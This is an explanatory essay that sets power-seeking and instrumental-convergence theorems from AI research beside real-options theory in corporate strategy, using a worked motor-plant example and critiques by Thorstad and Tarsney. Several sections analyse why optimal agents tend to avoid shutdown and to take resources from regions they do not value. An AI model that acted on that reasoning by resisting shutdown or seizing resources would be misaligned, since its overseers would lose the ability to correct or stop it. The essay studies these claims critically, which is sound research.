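# Power-seeking theorems and corporate strategy: keeping options open in decision theory and in firms

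## What it means to keep options open, for an agent and for a firm

An agent keeps its options open when it chooses now in a way that leaves more courses of action available later. Researchers in artificial intelligence and decision theory have proved theorems about when this is best for most goals an agent might have. Researchers in finance and management have studied the same behaviour in firms, which pay for flexibility when they delay an investment or build a factory that can change products. These researchers also study firms that run several businesses at once. The theorems matter to AI safety because an AI system that has reason to keep its options open may also have reason to resist shutdown. Firms are agents of a sort that already exist, so their behaviour can be compared with the theorems.

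### A choice between two plants

Suppose a firm that makes electric motors has not yet built its factory. A specialised plant costs 40 million dollars and can only make motors for washing machines. A flexible plant costs 60 million and can make motors for washing machines, pumps or lifts. The firm builds in the first year and picks a market in the second. To keep the example simple, we assume it stays in that market permanently. The diagram shows costs and yearly profits in millions of dollars.

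```
no plant --> specialised plant (-40) ----> washing machines (+20 a year)

no plant --> flexible plant (-60) ---+---> washing machines (+20 a year)
                                     +---> pumps            (+24 a year)
                                     +---> lifts            (+10 a year)
```

Each name in the diagram is a state the firm can be in, and each arrow is an action that takes it from one state to the next. Washing machines appear twice because serving that market from a specialised plant and from a flexible one are different states. A reward function assigns each state a number for how much the agent values being there. States, actions and rewards make up a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step choice in AI research. The rewards here are money, but they could be any numbers. A founder who cared only about better lifts would give lifts the highest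 reward and leave the arrows as they are. In larger models, an action can lead to any of several states, each with its own probability.

The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 by which the agent multiplies reward for each step of delay. Accountants use the same term for the matching percentage, so a firm that discounts at 10 per cent a year has a γ of about 0.91. A policy names an action for every state, and an optimal policy is one that yields the largest discounted total. A profit of r a year that starts two years from now is worth γ²r/(1−γ) today, which gives the two plants these values:

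- specialised plant: −40γ + 20γ²/(1−γ)
- flexible plant, making pump motors: −60γ + 24γ²/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.9 the specialised plant is worth 126 million and the flexible one 140.4 million, so the optimal policy is to build the flexible plant. At γ = 0.8 the specialised plant is worth more, at 32 million against 28.8 million. The two are worth the same at γ = 5/6. If washing machines were the best market, the specialised plant would be worth more at every γ between 0 and 1, because a firm that built the flexible plant would be paying for two markets it never meant to enter.

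When γ = 1, endless profits add up to infinity, so the usual convention is to compare average reward over unlimited time. A one-off building cost doesn't affect that average. A perfectly patient firm would therefore pay any finite sum for the flexible plant if pumps earned even slightly more than washing machines. Some of the strongest theorems assume this perfect patience.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove that, in graphs of this kind with certain symmetries, the branch with more options is optimal for most reward functions. In the diagram, for example, if we ignore the building costs and assign the four market profits at random to the four market states, the highest profit lands on the flexible side three times out of four. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so a person under physical restraint has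 little of it.

The motor firm in the diagram knows every reward before it builds, so it has no uncertainty to insure against. It will only ever use one of the three markets, but an onlooker who does not know the firm's goal has to guess which plant it will choose. Managers mostly buy flexibility because they themselves do not know what next year will bring.

### Options, premiums and steps that cannot be undone

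Suppose that pumps will earn either 30 million or 10 million a year, with equal chances, and that the firm finds out which only after building its plant. Pumps now earn 20 million on average, the same as washing machines, so a firm that had to commit to pumps in advance would gain nothing by it. With a flexible plant, the firm can make pumps if they earn 30 million and washing machines if they don't, for an average of 25 million a year. At γ = 0.9, the extra 5 million a year is worth 40.5 million today, while the extra building cost, discounted by one year, is 18 million. If pumps instead earn either 22 or 18 million, their average is still 20 million, but flexibility adds only 1 million a year, worth 8.1 million today. That is less than the extra building cost, so the specialised plant is the better buy.

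The flexible plant gives its owner a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a later business step. Trigeorgis and Reuer's 2017 review, *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, lists five basic kinds: options to defer an investment, to grow, to change scale, to switch inputs or outputs, and to abandon. The motor firm has an option to switch outputs, which it exercises when it starts making pumps. The additional 20 million is the option premium. In practice, the firm also has to accept delay, and its managers must give the option attention to keep it open.

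Both halves of the definition exclude things that people loosely call options. A firm with a specialised plant could enter the pump market some day by building a second factory, but so could anyone else, and Trigeorgis and Reuer would call that a mere possibility. They make a similar point about companies that start many small, unrelated ventures and call this an "options approach", since such ventures may give the company no clear claim on anything later. If a regulator or an earlier contract forces the firm to make pump motors, the firm has a duty rather than an option.

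The motor firm already holds an option to defer before it builds anything. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes making an irreversible investment as exercising, or "killing", the option to invest, and counts the lost chance to wait for news as part of the investment's cost. Building the flexible plant therefore uses up one option and creates another, so advice to "keep options open" does not settle whether the firm should build that plant or build nothing this year. Waiting also loses sales and risks letting a rival arrive first. In one of Pindyck's examples, waiting a year is worthwhile if the factory is expensive but loses money if it is cheap.

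All this depends on irreversibility, the part of a decision's cost that the firm cannot recover if it changes its mind. In Pindyck's example, the owner of a steel plant could sell it to another steel company, but other steel companies will pay little for it once demand for steel has fallen. Even office computers and trucks, which any industry can use, resell for well below their purchase price. The diagram shows irreversibility by having no arrow from either plant back to "no plant". According to Trigeorgis and Reuer, waiting has no value if the firm can undo its investment freely or faces no uncertainty.

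The theorems share the first of these conditions in a weaker form. Turner and colleagues show that if an agent can move between two states in a single step, in either direction, the states differ little in power when the agent is patient. The theorems have no counterpart to the second condition, because an agent in an MDP can know exactly what it wants and what will happen and still be more likely than not to take the larger branch.

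### Reach, diversification and resources

A firm is diversified when it operates several lines of business, related or unrelated. Diversification is different from flexibility, as the motor industry example shows. A firm that builds three specialised plants, one each for washing-machine, pump and lift motors, is diversified, but if all three markets shrink while demand for car motors grows, none of its plants can switch to making them. A firm that owns one flexible plant and makes only washing-machine motors is in a single business but can move into two more. A firm with 200 million dollars in the bank and no factory has no line of business, but it can enter any market where money is enough to get in.

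In an MDP, a diversified firm occupies one state, like any other firm. The theorems on open options concern the other states the firm can reach from there, which is a separate matter from how many businesses it already runs. Diversification is relevant to the theorems to the extent that the firm can move its machines, managers and knowledge from one business to another, which management researchers call redeployability.

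A valuable resource does not always give a firm many options. Cash widens the choice of almost any firm, while a steel plant may be worth far more than the cash and still make only steel. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) formalises this distinction using the probabilities of different outcomes that an agent can bring about. One position may offer everything another offers and more. A stronger kind of advantage extends what the agent can do in every direction, whatever its goal, and Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing capacity come close to this, with some idealisation. He adds that hardly any real choice offers either advantage in pure form, because each action closes off something that another leaves open. Even the flexible plant gives its owner more markets to choose from but leaves 20 million dollars less to spend on anything else.

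### The claim about goals, and why firms bear on it

The idea behind the theorems began as an informal argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They include protecting themselves, acquiring resources and using those resources efficiently. His standard illustration, developed in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot has reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because it would then win no more games, and reason to get money, because money would buy chess books and tutors. The same argument applies to most other goals, since most goals take physical or computational resources.

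The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the claim instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In his version, attaining certain instrumental values makes an agent more likely to reach its final goal, across many final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these values. He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would disrupt nearly any plan they have, not because they feel an urge to file.

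Bostrom's discussion has no separate heading for keeping options open, and Omohundro doesn't name it as a drive. Tarsney includes it in his list of proposed convergent goals, and notes that the concept of power plays little explicit role in either founding paper. The claim changed from "agents will want resources" to "agents will want to be able to reach many states" when researchers tried to prove theorems about it. This change is reasonable when resources let an agent reach more states, but they don't always do so, as the steel plant example shows.

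Bostrom also attached conditions that later summaries tend to drop. Acquiring more resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that can't easily obtain them or put them to use. If an agent has rivals of similar power, they may have already taken the available resources. Better technology is worth pursuing only if its benefits outweigh the effort and resources needed to obtain it, learn it and integrate it with what the agent already uses. These conditions matter little in Bostrom's main case, a superintelligent agent without serious opposition, but ordinary companies face them routinely.

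Firms are a useful comparison partly because they pursue goals over decades, and those goals vary: one wants quick profit, another growth, and a third to keep control in the family. They spend money on flexibility, which someone has to approve, and they leave accounts, investment records and share prices. There is also some reason to expect them to act more or less rationally. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that competitors profit from each other's irrational behaviour and so push each other out of it. He noted that this pressure corrects only the mistakes a competitor is currently exploiting, so firms may keep making others for a long time.

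The evidence on firms can be read in two opposed ways. On the convergence reading, companies with different products, owners and aims all end up paying for ways to wait, switch, expand and withdraw, because this freedom helps with almost any aim. If so, firms would be an example of what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted for machines.

On the price reading, firms buy flexibility when it is worth its price and otherwise turn it down, as the motor firm should when pump profits vary only between 18 and 22 million. A general liking for open options would then explain little. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, makes a related complaint about the theory. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, then power is useful by definition, and calling it useful is uninformative. Tarsney thinks the convergence claim contains some truth, but he doubts that it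 helps much in making predictions about an agent whose goals are unknown.

The power-seeking theorems model a single agent that both makes the choices and collects the reward. In a large company, managers choose how to spend shareholders' money. A manager whose salary and reputation depend on one firm may want it to enter a second line of business, even though shareholders who wanted a stake in that business could have bought shares in another company. Flexibility or diversification pursued for this reason would show that managers value their own career security, and would be weak evidence that keeping options open serves the firm's goals.

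The convergence reading implies that an onlooker who knows nothing of the motor firm's aims should expect it to choose the flexible plant. Under the price reading, the onlooker would first need to know how uncertain pump profits are, how patient the firm is, and whether the person who approves the extra 20 million is spending their own money.

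## What the theorems on optimal policies prove

Someone who does not know the motor firm's goal can still work out which plant is best for each possible goal and count how many goals each plant is best for. Turner and colleagues proved that when the two branches have a certain shape, the smaller branch is never best for more goals than the larger one. The argument is short, but it depends on exact definitions of "option", "power" and "most goals".

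### Options as visit distributions

Turner and colleagues first remove the rewards from the Markov decision process, leaving the states and the arrows. They describe each policy by its visit distribution, a list of the time the agent spends in each state, with later steps discounted. At γ = 0.9, a motor firm that builds the specialised plant spends 1 unit of time in "no plant", 0.9 units in "specialised plant" and 8.1 units in its market. The last figure is the sum of 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 and so on. Multiplying each entry by its state's reward and adding the results gives the policy's value. With −40 for the plant and 20 for the market, that is −36 + 162 = 126 million, the same figure as before.

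F(s) is the set of visit distributions an agent can choose from at state s. At "no plant" the firm has four, one through the specialised plant and three through the flexible one. The theorems compare these sets, so an option here is a whole future, not just a next step.

A policy is dominated if no goal makes it the only best policy, and parts of the theorems exclude dominated policies. If the firm could switch between pumps and lifts every year, alternating would be dominated because it would never earn strictly more than staying in the better market.

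### The POWER of a state

POWER, in capitals, measures how well an agent can do from a state on average, across many possible goals:

```
POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average over goals of [best value from s − reward of s]
```

The subtraction removes the reward of the agent's current state, which the agent collects whatever it does next. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step. Without it, the figure would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

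Suppose each state's reward is a separate random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A dead end leaves the agent a single future, worth 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2. If the agent can settle permanently in either of two states, it takes the better one. The chance that both rewards fall below x is x², so the larger reward averages 2/3, which is the POWER. With n such states to choose from, the POWER is n/(n+1).

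By this measure the specialised plant has a POWER of 1/2 and the flexible plant 3/4. Both figures hold at every γ, because the firm enters its market one step after building. A forced wait lowers POWER. If the flexible plant had to stand idle for a year before the firm could choose a market, its POWER during that year would be (1−γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4, or 0.725 at γ = 0.9.

POWER grows quickly with the first few options and then levels off, because the rewards in this example cannot exceed 1. A second lasting choice adds 1/6 to POWER, while a tenth adds 1/110. An agent with hundreds of options gains very little, on average, from another hundred.

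### Copies, orbits and the swap

One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the names of some states in pairs turns every future in the smaller set into a future in the larger set. In the motor firm's graph, we swap "specialised plant" with "flexible plant", and the specialised plant's washing-machine market with the flexible plant's. The path through the specialised plant then becomes one of the three paths through the flexible plant, with the same 1, 0.9 and 8.1 units of time. The flexible branch therefore contains a copy of the specialised branch and has two more futures.

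The same kind of relabelling defines "most goals". If we take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way, the resulting functions form an orbit. With seven states and seven different rewards, an orbit has 5,040 members. Turner and colleagues say a statement holds for most goals if, leaving out ties, it is true for at least half the members of every orbit.

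The proof pairs each goal that favours the small branch with one that favours the large branch. With the rewards in the original example and γ = 0.8, the specialised plant is worth 32 million and the flexible one 28.8 million. To get the paired goal, we swap the two plants' rewards with each other, and do the same for the two washing-machine states. The flexible plant now costs 40 million and the specialised one 60 million, while the market profits don't change because both washing-machine states earned 20 million. The flexible plant is then worth 44.8 million and the specialised one 16 million.

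This reversal happens whatever the numbers are. After the swap, the flexible plant offers everything the specialised plant offered before, plus pumps and lifts, so it is worth at least as much as the specialised plant was. The specialised plant now offers only one of the futures the flexible plant offered before, so it is worth no more than the flexible plant was. If the specialised plant was strictly better before, the flexible plant must be strictly better now. Repeating the swap restores the original rewards, so no two goals share a partner. Each goal that favours the specialised plant therefore has its own partner that favours the flexible one, so at least as many goals favour the flexible plant as favour the specialised one. Turner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the same chain of inequalities for an onlooker who assigns probabilities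 to goals instead of having a single goal in mind.

The swap exchanges building costs along with profits, so the result depends in large part on hypothetical goals under which the flexible plant is cheaper to build. The argument does not settle whether the count would still favor the flexible plant if everyone knew the prices.

### Which results need unlimited patience

Three of the paper's results matter most for the comparison with firms, and they have different conditions.

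- Proposition 6.6 compares two states. If F(s) contains a copy of the undominated futures in F(s′), then s tends to have at least as much POWER as s′, at every γ from 0 to 1.
- Proposition 6.9 compares two actions at the same state. Suppose the futures that begin with action a contain a copy of those that begin with a′. Then a tends to lead to at least as much POWER, provided that a′ never leads back to the starting state. Action a also tends to be optimal at least as often, provided that the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them. Both parts hold at every γ from 0 to 1.
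- Theorem 6.13 compares groups of long-run patterns, such as staying in one state forever or going round a cycle. If one group contains a copy of another, and neither shares any states with the agent's remaining undominated patterns, then an agent that maximises average reward tends to end up in the larger group. This is the case of γ = 1.

POWER is already an average over goals, so in the statements about POWER, the shuffling behind "tends to" applies to the onlooker's probabilities about goals. If the onlooker treats every state alike, as in the uniform example, shuffling changes nothing and the inequality holds outright.

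Only Theorem 6.13 assumes unlimited patience. The two propositions cover even an agent that cares almost entirely about next year, but they require the branches to match step for step. Suppose the flexible plant takes two years to build and the specialised plant takes one. No renaming of states can turn a path that reaches its market at the second step into one that reaches it at the third, so the propositions no longer apply. Theorem 6.13 still applies, because an extra year of building makes no difference to an average over unlimited time. Its comparison depends on the number of lasting markets, three against one, and not on how the firm reaches them.

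All three results assume an endless sequence of steps, since a visit distribution adds up visits over time with no final date. This assumption matters less for an impatient agent. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. If each step is a year, an agent that expected to close down in ten years would therefore choose in much the same way as one that expected to continue forever. The model fits a patient agent with a fixed closing date less well.

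Results at γ = 1 do not automatically apply to a very patient agent whose γ is slightly below 1. POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave to future work whether the claim about which actions are optimal carries over in the same way.

The conclusion about shutdown rests on the γ = 1 results. A state that the agent can never leave is a single long-run pattern, and when several others are available, an agent that maximises average reward tends to end up in one of them. If designers represent shutdown as such a state, the agent has to avoid entering it to reach any of the others. The same reasoning shows that in the video game Pac-Man, where touching a ghost ends the game, most reward functions favour escaping the nearest ghost. A robot that idles in the middle of a room can move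 on later, so the theorem implies only that it tends not to stay there forever.

### When the powerful state is out of the way

A move that leads to more POWER is not always the best move for most goals. The forum post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* explains why with an example suggested by Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper. Someone leaving school can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. They can still go to college after finishing trade school.

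```
start --+--> college -------+--> career A
        |                   +--> career B
        |
        +--> trade school --+--> career C
                            +--> college
```

Trade school keeps all three careers open, so a perfectly patient person has a POWER of 3/4 there and only 2/3 at college. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, going straight to college is optimal two times out of three, because trade school is a detour for everyone except people who want career C. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give the same figures for an abstract graph, in which the move with more POWER is optimal for only 1/3 of goals.

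The 1/3 is correct if only the careers have rewards, or if staying at trade school permanently is itself the third career. If trade school is instead a passing stage with its own random reward, drawn like the others, someone bound for career A would go there first whenever a year of trade school was worth more than a year of the career. The share of goals that begin with trade school would then rise from 1/3 to 1/2. In either case, more POWER does not make trade school the better first move for most goals.

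The example is consistent with the theorems. The futures through trade school do not contain a copy of those through college, because trade school leads to careers A and B a step later. Theorem 6.13 correctly implies that people tend to end up in A or B rather than C, but it determines their first move only at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of lasting outcomes. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. The choice between the two motor plants is one example. A firm that could convert its plant later would be in a position more like the school-leaver's, and might do better to go straight to the product it wants.

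POWER also differs from the count because it depends on how much an agent can earn on average. The count records only which action is best for each goal, whether by one dollar or a hundred million, so a branch can be best for most goals and be worth very little extra.

### Agents that do not optimise

The results so far assume that the agent finds the best policy, and another appendix to the 2021 paper shows how much this assumption matters. In one state, the agent has an astronomically large number of actions, half leading to one outcome and half to another. In a second state, two actions each lead to a different rare outcome, and all the rest lead to a third. An optimal agent has more POWER in the second state because it can choose among three outcomes instead of two. An agent that learns by trying actions at random would almost certainly never find the two rare outcomes, so in practice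 it can reach more outcomes from the first state.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent optimises. It covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome. Such a procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if a single shuffle turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

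The main illustration of the theorems is Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. We can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in six ways. An agent that picks the highest value chooses death in two of the six and fruit in the other four. If we take either assignment that favours death and swap death's value with the cherry's, we get one that favours fruit. Swapping it with the apple's instead gives a different one that favours fruit.

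The general theorem applies when there are n shuffles that each reverse the preference, always produce settings the procedure can accept, and never produce the same setting as one another. In each orbit, at least n times as many settings then favour B as favour A, so B is favoured in at least n/(n+1) of the settings that are not ties. The 2021 paper left open the question of whether a million such symmetries would make the tendency stronger than a single one does, and this theorem shows that they do.

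The flexible plant is optimal for three in four goals when n = 3 and γ = 1. That share falls as the firm becomes less patient. As γ approaches 0, the firm cares only about the reward attached to the plant itself, and each plant is optimal for half of the goals.

The theorem also applies to an agent that always picks the worst outcome and to one that settles for anything good enough, both of which tend towards the larger set. An agent that chooses an ending at random lands in the larger set more often whatever the setting is. These agents are hardly seeking power in the ordinary sense, so the result is closer to a fact about large sets than to one about ambition. The theorem counts the settings in which B is more likely than A without measuring the difference, which may be slight in each of them. The main exception to the theorem is a procedure that ignores its setting and always picks the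 same outcome from the smaller set, such as a motor firm whose managers would make washing-machine motors whatever the owners wanted.

Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items in a series of dangerous rooms. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items can't make it go elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms would stay in the first only if the key there were worth more than the sword further on, and swapping the two rewards would then make it fetch the sword. On this view, weak algorithms have shown little power-seeking because they couldn't carry out the plans it requires.

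This extension addresses part of a criticism that Turner later made of his earlier work. In May 2023 he added a note to his forum post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He said the post gave an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. Reward changes a neural network while it learns, but the finished network need not have reward as its goal. In the note, he credits the 2022 paper with treating reward functions more realistically. But in that paper, Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that the step from different training rewards to different internal goals is speculation.

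### Ways back, cycles and uneven odds

The results are much weaker when an agent can undo its choices, because two states that lead to each other in one step differ little in POWER. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is less than (1−γ)/γ, which is about 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

Cycles cause a different problem. Suppose one branch ends in a single resting state and the other offers three separate loops, each alternating between two states. Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply, because a renaming cannot turn a resting state into a loop. With uniform random rewards and γ = 1, the larger branch is still optimal for most goals, but the share is 67.5 per cent instead of the 75 per cent it would be with three resting states. The share is lower because the average of two rewards is less likely to be very high than a single reward. Longer loops would lower it further.

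Chance can also prevent two sets of options from matching. If a product launch succeeds 90 per cent of the time in one market and 85 per cent in another, no renaming makes the two futures identical, even if they look similar to a manager. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance makes their symmetry condition hard to satisfy, and they hope later results will cover sets of options that are almost alike. They also caution that the agent lacks some information in most real tasks, and that trained agents are rarely optimal.

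The theorems' conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the tendency can persist where they fail. In the example with loops, the larger branch keeps most of its lead. But in such cases, a claim about a particular agent or firm needs its own calculation.

### How the count depends on the division into states

The number of lasting outcomes a choice leads to can depend on what the modeller treats as a single state. In the diagram, the specialised plant leads to one washing-machine market. If we divide that market into five regions, let the firm settle in any one of them, and give each region its own reward, the specialised plant has five lasting outcomes to the alternative's three. At γ = 1 it is then optimal for five goals in eight, although the plant itself is unchanged.

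An extreme version of this objection adds a log of past actions to the description of each state. An agent with three buttons can then reach three different states at every step, even if the buttons do nothing, because the logs differ. If each log can have its own reward, the tree of reachable states has the same shape from every position, so all positions have the same POWER. A defender can reply that the division into states is not arbitrary for an actual AI system, because its designers choose what it observes and what its rewards depend on. This reply is fair for a system with a known design, but it is harder to apply to a firm, because nobody has written down the list of states its owners care about.

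The choice also affects the retargetability theorem. Suppose Montezuma's Revenge begins with a trap that kills the player unless they climb down. A procedure retargetable over its first actions tends not to climb down, because there are four other actions, whereas one retargetable over final outcomes tends to climb down, because a surviving player can reach more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli worry only about the second kind of retargetability, which they also consider more useful.

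In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) uses this dependence to pose a dilemma. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network in which the agent can move between any two states but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do by staying active, so by Proposition 6.9 most reward functions favour entering it.

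Defenders of the power-seeking argument might accept this conclusion. Thorstad argues that the danger would then be easy to remedy by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. Or they might object that a sophisticated agent would see how similar the sheep-counting states are and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this objection, but he points out that defenders who make it must give up the counting argument. If a thousand states can matter no more than one, we can infer little about whether an agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

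The proposition is still true, since an agent with randomly shuffled rewards would tend to enter Dreamland. A defender could also count only differences that are likely to matter to an agent's goals, so that counting sheep would be one outcome and running a factory would be many. This rule seems right, but applying it requires some knowledge of the agent's goals, and the count was supposed to work without that knowledge.

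### What shuffled goals say about one agent

Thorstad also questions the step from what most goals favor to what a particular agent will do. He imagines an agent that assigns a value of 3 to being shut down, 2 to each of two states in one room and 1 to each of two states in another. This agent will shut itself down. Most ways of shuffling those values among the five states would make it stay active, but the agent acts on the values it has. The shuffles are relevant only if it could easily have ended up with one of them, and the model includes no training process from which we could judge whether it could.

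His everyday example is a man who can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three quarters of the ways to shuffle these values among the four acts make a crime the man's favourite. But the longer list doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, because his values came from upbringing and learning and weren't assigned at random.

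Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They write that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. The count is meant for someone with no such information. They add that even careful designers may find it hard to specify rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking, but the theorems do not prove this claim about design. The 2022 paper has a better answer, because it shuffles the inputs to a training process. Developers do change those inputs, and a process that can train an agent for many tasks must respond to the changes, so it could realistically produce agents with other goals. How often developers would choose the inputs that produce such agents is still unknown.

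Thorstad also objects that showing agents tend to keep options open does not show that they would go to any length to do so. An agent might, for example, want POWER in order to save whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture the stronger claim that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

The objection about particular agents applies at least as strongly to firms. An onlooker who learns that the motor firm's founder spent ten years designing washing machines has a better guide to what the firm will do than the count.

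## Theorems about gathering resources and about finite choices

The theorems on optimal policies compare the futures an agent can reach over an endless sequence of steps. They do not represent resources separately, so the motor firm's cash and machines matter only through the states they lead to. Two other models are closer to how firms make one-off decisions. One gives the agent resources to gather and spend, and the other, Tarsney's, covers a finite sequence of choices. Neither uses a discount rate.

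An acquisition is a useful test for both kinds of theorem. Suppose the motor firm has 50 million dollars, exactly enough to buy either a fan maker or a valve maker. An onlooker who doesn't know what the firm wants tries to predict which it will buy.

### Regions, resources and lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions. At every step the agent takes one action in each region, and that action and the region's current state determine the region's next state. The agent also has resources to allocate among the regions, and its allocation to a region determines which actions it can take there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones, and the agent keeps whatever it does not allocate. Resources include technologies as well as energy and matter. Space travel, for example, can be a resource the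 agent needs for its actions to affect distant regions.

The agent acts for a finite number of steps and then halts. It assigns a value to each region's final state and chooses the plan with the highest total value, ignoring what happens along the way. This model roughly fits a private-equity fund that must sell its companies and repay its investors after ten years, but it is a poor fit for a family firm that wants steady dividends.

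An agent is indifferent to a region if the region's final state makes no difference to the total. Anything the agent does there serves its aims in other regions. The theorems concern two kinds of plan for gathering resources:

- A free lunch produces new resources in a region without needing any from outside.
- A cheap lunch needs some resources, but it returns all of them and produces new ones at some point.

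The paper's example of a cheap lunch is building solar panels, which takes energy at first and returns it later. The formal definition is stricter than the example because it requires every step to return what went into it. Panels that take three years to return the energy used to build them qualify only if a step lasts at least three years.

With time steps of one year, the fan maker is a cheap lunch if the motor firm can sell the fan maker's machines and stock for 60 million within the year, recovering the 50 million it spent and gaining 10 million more. The valve maker might earn 12 million a year for decades and be the better purchase. But if it owns little that anyone else would buy, the motor firm won't recover its 50 million within a year, so the valve maker is not a cheap lunch and the theorems do not cover it.

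### What the three theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 concerns a region the agent is indifferent to. If an optimal plan leaves enough resources unused for a "cheap lunch" there, then at least one optimal plan takes new resources from the region. This shows only that taking them does no harm, since the agent might do equally well by leaving the region alone.

Theorem 2 also assumes that the agent has a use for the resources. Let u be the best result the agent can get across all the other regions without drawing on this one. If the resources gained from a cheap lunch would make possible a plan that does better than u, every optimal plan takes new resources from the region.

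Theorem 3 extends this to a region the agent cares about. Let c be the difference in value between the region's best and worst states, which is the most the agent could lose by spoiling it. If the gain elsewhere is greater than c, every optimal plan still takes new resources from the region. This is because a plan that takes nothing is worth at most u plus the value of the region's best state. A plan that uses the lunch is worth more than u + c plus the value of the worst state, which equals u plus the value of the best state.

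Suppose the motor firm's founder grew up beside the fan factory and would give up 5 million to keep it as it is. If selling the machines would let the firm gain 8 million elsewhere, every optimal plan takes something from the fan maker. If the gain would be 3 million, the theorem does not apply, and the firm might take something or leave the factory as it is.

Each of these theorems applies to one region at a time, so they are a poor guide to a choice between two acquisitions. Suppose the valve maker also has assets that would sell for 60 million, and the motor firm has a use for only 10 million more. The motor firm can then do without either company by buying the other, so the condition in Theorem 2 fails for both. If the onlooker treats the two companies as a single region, the theorem applies again, but it implies only that the motor firm will take resources from at least one of them.

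### Six bits in two regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, and an X can never change. In each region, at each step, the agent can burn one bit, which turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to switch a bit between 0 and 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by how much it values a 1 in each region.

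A small case with two regions shows how the theorems work. Region H starts as 1 0 1, region G starts as 0 0 0, and the agent has no energy. Each 1 in G is worth one point and each 1 in H is worth w points. If w is 0, the agent burns all three bits in H and uses the energy to turn G into 1 1 1, for 3 points. Without H, it would have to burn one of G's bits to switch another, and it would end with 1 point. The best plan changes as the agent cares more about H:

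| Value of a 1 in H (w) | H at the end | G at the end | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X X X | 1 1 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | X X X | 1 1 1 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 1 X 1 | 1 1 X | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 1 X 1 | 1 1 X | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 1 1 1 | 1 X X | 5.5 |

Energy from H adds 2 points in G, and the agent can lose at most 3w in H, so Theorem 3 applies when w is below 2/3. This includes an agent that destroys H (w = 0.4) and one that burns only the 0 it had no use for (w = 0.6). The theorem guarantees at least one action that produces resources, but it does not determine how much the agent takes. When w is 0.8, the theorem no longer applies, although the agent still burns the 0. When w is 1.5, the agent takes nothing from H and burns two of G's bits instead.

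Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent either strips or rearranges each region, and add that people living in H would probably dislike the result, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that the theorems do not support this further claim, because designers could give H a large weight and resources would then flow into it, as in the bottom row of the table. He also finds the results on indifferent agents unsurprising, and gives the example that he cares little for coffee beans and grinds them every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect their theorems to look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

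Buyers of companies differ in the same way as the agents in the table. One sells an unused warehouse and keeps the product lines running, while another sells everything. Theorem 3 can apply to both, so predicting what will happen to the fan maker requires knowing how much the buyer values it.

### Where cost enters and where it disappears

In the model, the agent cannot use the same resource in two regions at once, and some actions consume resources permanently. Paying a purchase price is one such action, and the price can easily cancel the gain from the purchase. If the fan maker's owners know that its assets would sell for 60 million, they will ask for about 60 million, and the motor firm will gain nothing.

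An agent that can take what it wants does not face this problem. In the model, it trades with others only if it gains more by trading than by using force. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent such values only as preferences about final states, because their agent's utility does not depend on how it reached them.

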